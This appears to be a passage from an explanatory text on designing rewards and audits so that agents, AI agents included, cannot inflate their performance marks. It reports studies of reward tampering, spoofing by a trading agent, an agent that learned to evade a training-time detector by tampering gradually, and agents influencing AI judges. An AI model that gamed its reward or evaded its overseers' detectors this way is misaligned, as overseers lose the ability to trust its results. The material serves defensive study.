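Suppose five valuers would each give a mark of 50, and the agent wants a combined mark of 60. The table shows the agent's lowest total cost if moving a valuer's mark by d points costs d²/100, and if moving it any distance costs 1.

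| Combined mark | Variable cost only | Fixed cost only |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five | 5 | 1 |
| Mean of the middle three | 4 | 2 |
| Median | 3 | 3 |

If costs are variable, the mean is safest because the agent has to move all five valuers by 10 points each, but only three to move the median. If costs are fixed, the median is safer because the agent can raise the mean, but not the median, by moving one valuer from 50 to 100. Hernando-Veciana proves that the mean is best without fixed costs and the median is best without variable costs. When both kinds of cost matter and the valuers would otherwise agree, the best choice is a *trimmed mean*, which drops the highest and lowest valuations. If only variable costs matter but some valuers are harder to move than others, the principal should weight each valuer in proportion to the cost of moving them slightly further.

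Honest persuasion probably takes more effort for a larger change in valuation, because a larger change needs more evidence. Bribing a valuer or breaking into its records may take about the same effort whatever the size of the change. The same may be true of fooling an AI judge, if a phrase that gains a few extra points can also gain fifty. A median of AI judges would then be safer than a mean, but only if the judges have different weaknesses. A single trick that works on all of them would move the median as well as the mean. Rating agencies had a related problem, as competition for the same customers made them all more lenient.

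### Smaller stakes

The principal can also limit the distortion of a market price by keeping the agent's stake w small. If each contract moves the price by 0.02 points and the principal can tolerate a distortion of 0.5 points, the stake should be no more than 25. This follows from the price-impact model and is supported by laboratory and field evidence that thin markets are easier to move. However, a smaller stake also weakens the reward for honest work that raises the price.

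The principal has to count everything the agent gains from a higher price, including gains that the principal does not pay. On the cryptocurrency market Mango Markets, a trader spent $10 million to inflate the price of a token. According to Hernando-Veciana, the trader then borrowed and withdrew more than $116 million, using the token as collateral, and defaulted. No employer had set the trader's stake in the token's price. An agent that can place side bets on its own project, or borrow against it, can likewise create a large stake even if its official reward is small.

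### Keeping the agent away from its valuers

An agent has fewer ways to influence valuers it didn't choose and can't contact. The principal can assign them at random and give them their own access to the project's records. This would prevent rating shopping and make threats and flattery harder. But the valuers would also miss some true and useful information from the agent. The principal could pass on the agent's written comments after checking a sample of their factual claims, although this takes time and the agent could still report selectively.

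Decoupled approval, a training method that Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, protects the reward even though the agent can still influence the feedback process. At each step, the agent chooses an action to take and independently samples another from the same policy for the overseer to rate. Training adjusts the agent only on that rating.

Suppose an agent works half the time and tampers half the time. The overseer would rate working at 10 and tampering at 0, but whenever the agent actually tampers, every rating goes up by 20. In ordinary training, working earns 10 and tampering earns 20, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the ratings of both actions include the extra 20 half the time. Working then averages 20 and tampering averages 10, which preserves the true difference.

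The guarantee holds only if tampering raises all ratings equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails when an action raises its own rating more than the ratings of other actions, as when an agent persuades its overseer that persuasion is good work.

In a test of the method, an agent collected apples in a simulated 3D room. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback, so the agent could change the feedback by pushing the blocks.

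| Training method | Runs with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of each action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing long-run reward with approval of one action at a time, which is the idea behind MONA. Decoupling removed most of the remaining problem. The approval came from a network trained on the true reward, so the agent had a much better overseer than most projects could provide. People may find it harder to judge actions that the agent didn't take, because they have to imagine the results. The method also can't use a market price directly, since the price responds to the action the agent took.

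### Penalising manipulation that a detector recognises

Byrd (*Learning Not to Spoof*, 2022) tried to train a trading agent to avoid *spoofing*, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to give a false impression of demand. The simulated market had about 1,000 other traders, including ten that predicted prices from the list of unfilled orders. A reinforcement learning agent that sought only profit learned to spoof without being told to. It made about $61,800 a day, compared with $517 for a trader that followed a simple honest rule.

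Before introducing this agent, Byrd had trained a detector on sequences of 20 order actions, some of them from a program written to spoof. The detector gives each sequence a score Θ between 0 and 1. Byrd then used it to discourage spoofing, by changing the agent's reward for a profitable trade to

profit × (1 − Θ).

In another version, the detector makes the agent less likely to choose an action that would make its recent history look like spoofing. With the penalty, the agent's average detector score fell from 0.755 to 0.072, and it still made about $20,000 a day. With the adjusted choices, the score fell to 0.043, and the agent made about $22,000 a day.

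These results are weaker than they look, because the detector that guided the agent also judged whether it had stopped spoofing. The guided agents earned about 40 times as much as an agent following the honest rule. The traders who relied on unfilled orders lost about $84,000 or more on average, compared with less than $2,000 when the agent followed that rule. These figures could come from a legitimate strategy that the honest rule missed or from a form of spoofing that the detector didn't recognise. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only behaviour that the detector recognises.

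The penalty must also be large enough to make honest trading the better choice. If manipulation earns ten times as much as honest trading, the detector must give manipulation a score above 0.9.

A detector used by Uesato and colleagues caught every case of tampering by an agent trained without it. When they used it to penalize a new agent during training, that agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of runs. A principal should therefore keep at least one detector out of training and use it only to check for tampering.

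### Checking what the agent would learn

The method in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) starts with examples free of manipulation, unlike a detector, which needs examples of manipulation. The agent uses these manipulation-free examples to learn a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, and a value function. Together these represent what the agent currently values.

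When a new experience brings a reward far from the prediction, the method makes two temporary copies of the agent. One trains for a while with the new experience and the other without it. The method then estimates how each copy would behave and scores both according to the agent's current values. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

Suppose an agent has learned to earn reward by moving a box upwards, and then finds a button that gives a bonus of 5. To keep reaching the button, it must move the box down. The copy that learns from the bonus would spend its time at the button, which would score low under the current values, so the agent discards the experience. If the agent can reach the button without interfering with the box, it accepts the bonus.

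In four small grid tasks and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited the flaws in the reward. The checks made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. A simpler method skipped the checks and kept using the reward model from the early examples. It did equally well in five of the seven tasks, and the checks helped where that model contained errors.

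If the estimated score of every relevant policy is within ε of its true value, accepting an experience can't reduce true performance by more than 2ε compared with rejecting it. The limit applies to each experience separately, so small losses could still add up over many experiences.

The method depends on a sound starting point. Without early training on clean examples, the agent exploited the reward as an ordinary agent did. If the agent already values the flawed measure, the method will let it pursue that measure further. In one task, a bucket made all the tomatoes look watered, and the agent avoided the trick only when it used a model of the world that still distinguished watered tomatoes from dry ones. For an agent paid on marks, clean examples could come from small projects whose outcomes were known quickly, or from projects whose valuers the agent couldn't reach. An agent that has already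 spent months learning that high marks are good would be a poor candidate for the method.

### How to audit marks

Before a project begins, the principal should decide when valuations will take place and record who makes each one and what evidence they see. Otherwise, the principal can't later tell whether an odd valuation is suspicious or just reflects an unusual project.

The most direct check is to compare marks with outcomes. If the difference between a mark and the outcome typically varies by 15 points from project to project, it takes about 71 settled projects to have an 80% chance of detecting average inflation of 5 points. That could take years, and honest optimism would produce the same inflation. Accurate marks don't rule out manipulation either. In Stein's model, investors correct for manipulation exactly, but the manipulation still damages the company.

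The timing of changes gives earlier evidence. The principal can look for prices that rise shortly before valuation dates and fall soon after, and compare these movements with those around randomly chosen dates. For ratings and forecasts, it can check whether the agent tends to report good news just before a valuation and bad news just after. Cornerstone Research's *A Contextual Approach to Benchmark Manipulation Claims* warns that ordinary trading can create the same price pattern, such as when traders protect themselves against risk or index funds adjust their holdings. The evidence is stronger if the pattern grows with the agent's stake.

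The principal can also have each project valued twice, once by someone the agent can reach and once by someone it can't. If the gap between the two valuations varies by 10 points from project to project, 32 projects are enough to detect an average gap of 5 before the projects settle. A gap doesn't prove manipulation, because the agent may have given its valuers useful information, but outcomes can help show which happened. Suppose the valuers in contact with the agent give an average of 60 and the others give 50. If the projects later settle at an average of 59, the agent was mostly informing its valuers, whereas an average of 50 means it was mostly misleading them.

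Finally, the principal should keep some valuations secret and hold them at random times. If announced valuations are consistently higher than secret ones, the agent may be preparing for the announced dates. Secrecy also reduces the agent's incentive to distort prices. Suppose the agent knows that the valuer will read the price at one of five times, but doesn't know which one. It then has to distort the price at all five, so its expected profit falls just as it does when the valuation is an average of five prices.

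The drawback is that an honest agent can't correct a mistake in a valuation it doesn't know about. A capable agent may also guess that secret valuers exist and try to influence them, as OpenAI's agents did with a judge they only imagined.

### The running example with a better reward

The principal can redesign the reward for the four-quarter project. It sets the starting mark at 40 before it chooses an agent, so the agent can't make the project look worse at the outset. It pays the agent a fixed 2 after each of the first three quarters, regardless of the marks. Each quarter it takes the median valuation from five valuers it has chosen, whom the agent can't contact. At settlement, an independent party measures the outcome, and the agent receives whatever it is still owed. An honest agent receives 4 at settlement, for a total of 2 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 10.

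The marks no longer affect the agent's pay directly, but they still help the principal decide whether to continue. If the agent is an AI system, the developer can also use the marks in training through the shaping formula. The developer should train the agent on complete runs with a matching discount factor, because an agent that never incurs the charge at settlement could still learn to inflate early marks. If the valuers are AI forecasters, joint scoring rules can reduce their incentive to steer the principal towards predictable projects.

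The table shows what the agent could still gain if it found a way around these protections.

| What the agent does | Honest pay | Pay with manipulation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all three interim marks by 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Keeps a worthless project going until settlement, when the principal would have cancelled it after one quarter | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Raises the first mark above 60 to win a budget of 12, which adds 8 to the outcome | 10 | 18 | 8 |
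| Adds 20 to the measured outcome | 10 | 30 | 20 |

The principal can remove the agent's gain from prolonging a worthless project by paying the remaining 4 when it cancels the project, but it then pays for work the agent never does. It can also deduct the extra budget of 12 from the outcome, which turns the gain of 8 into a loss of 4.

The scheme has no similar correction for a false final measurement. A later check, such as a year of sales figures, could expose the error. But if the principal waits for that check before paying, the sales figures become the new outcome. The agent then waits another year for its money and has a reason to inflate sales.
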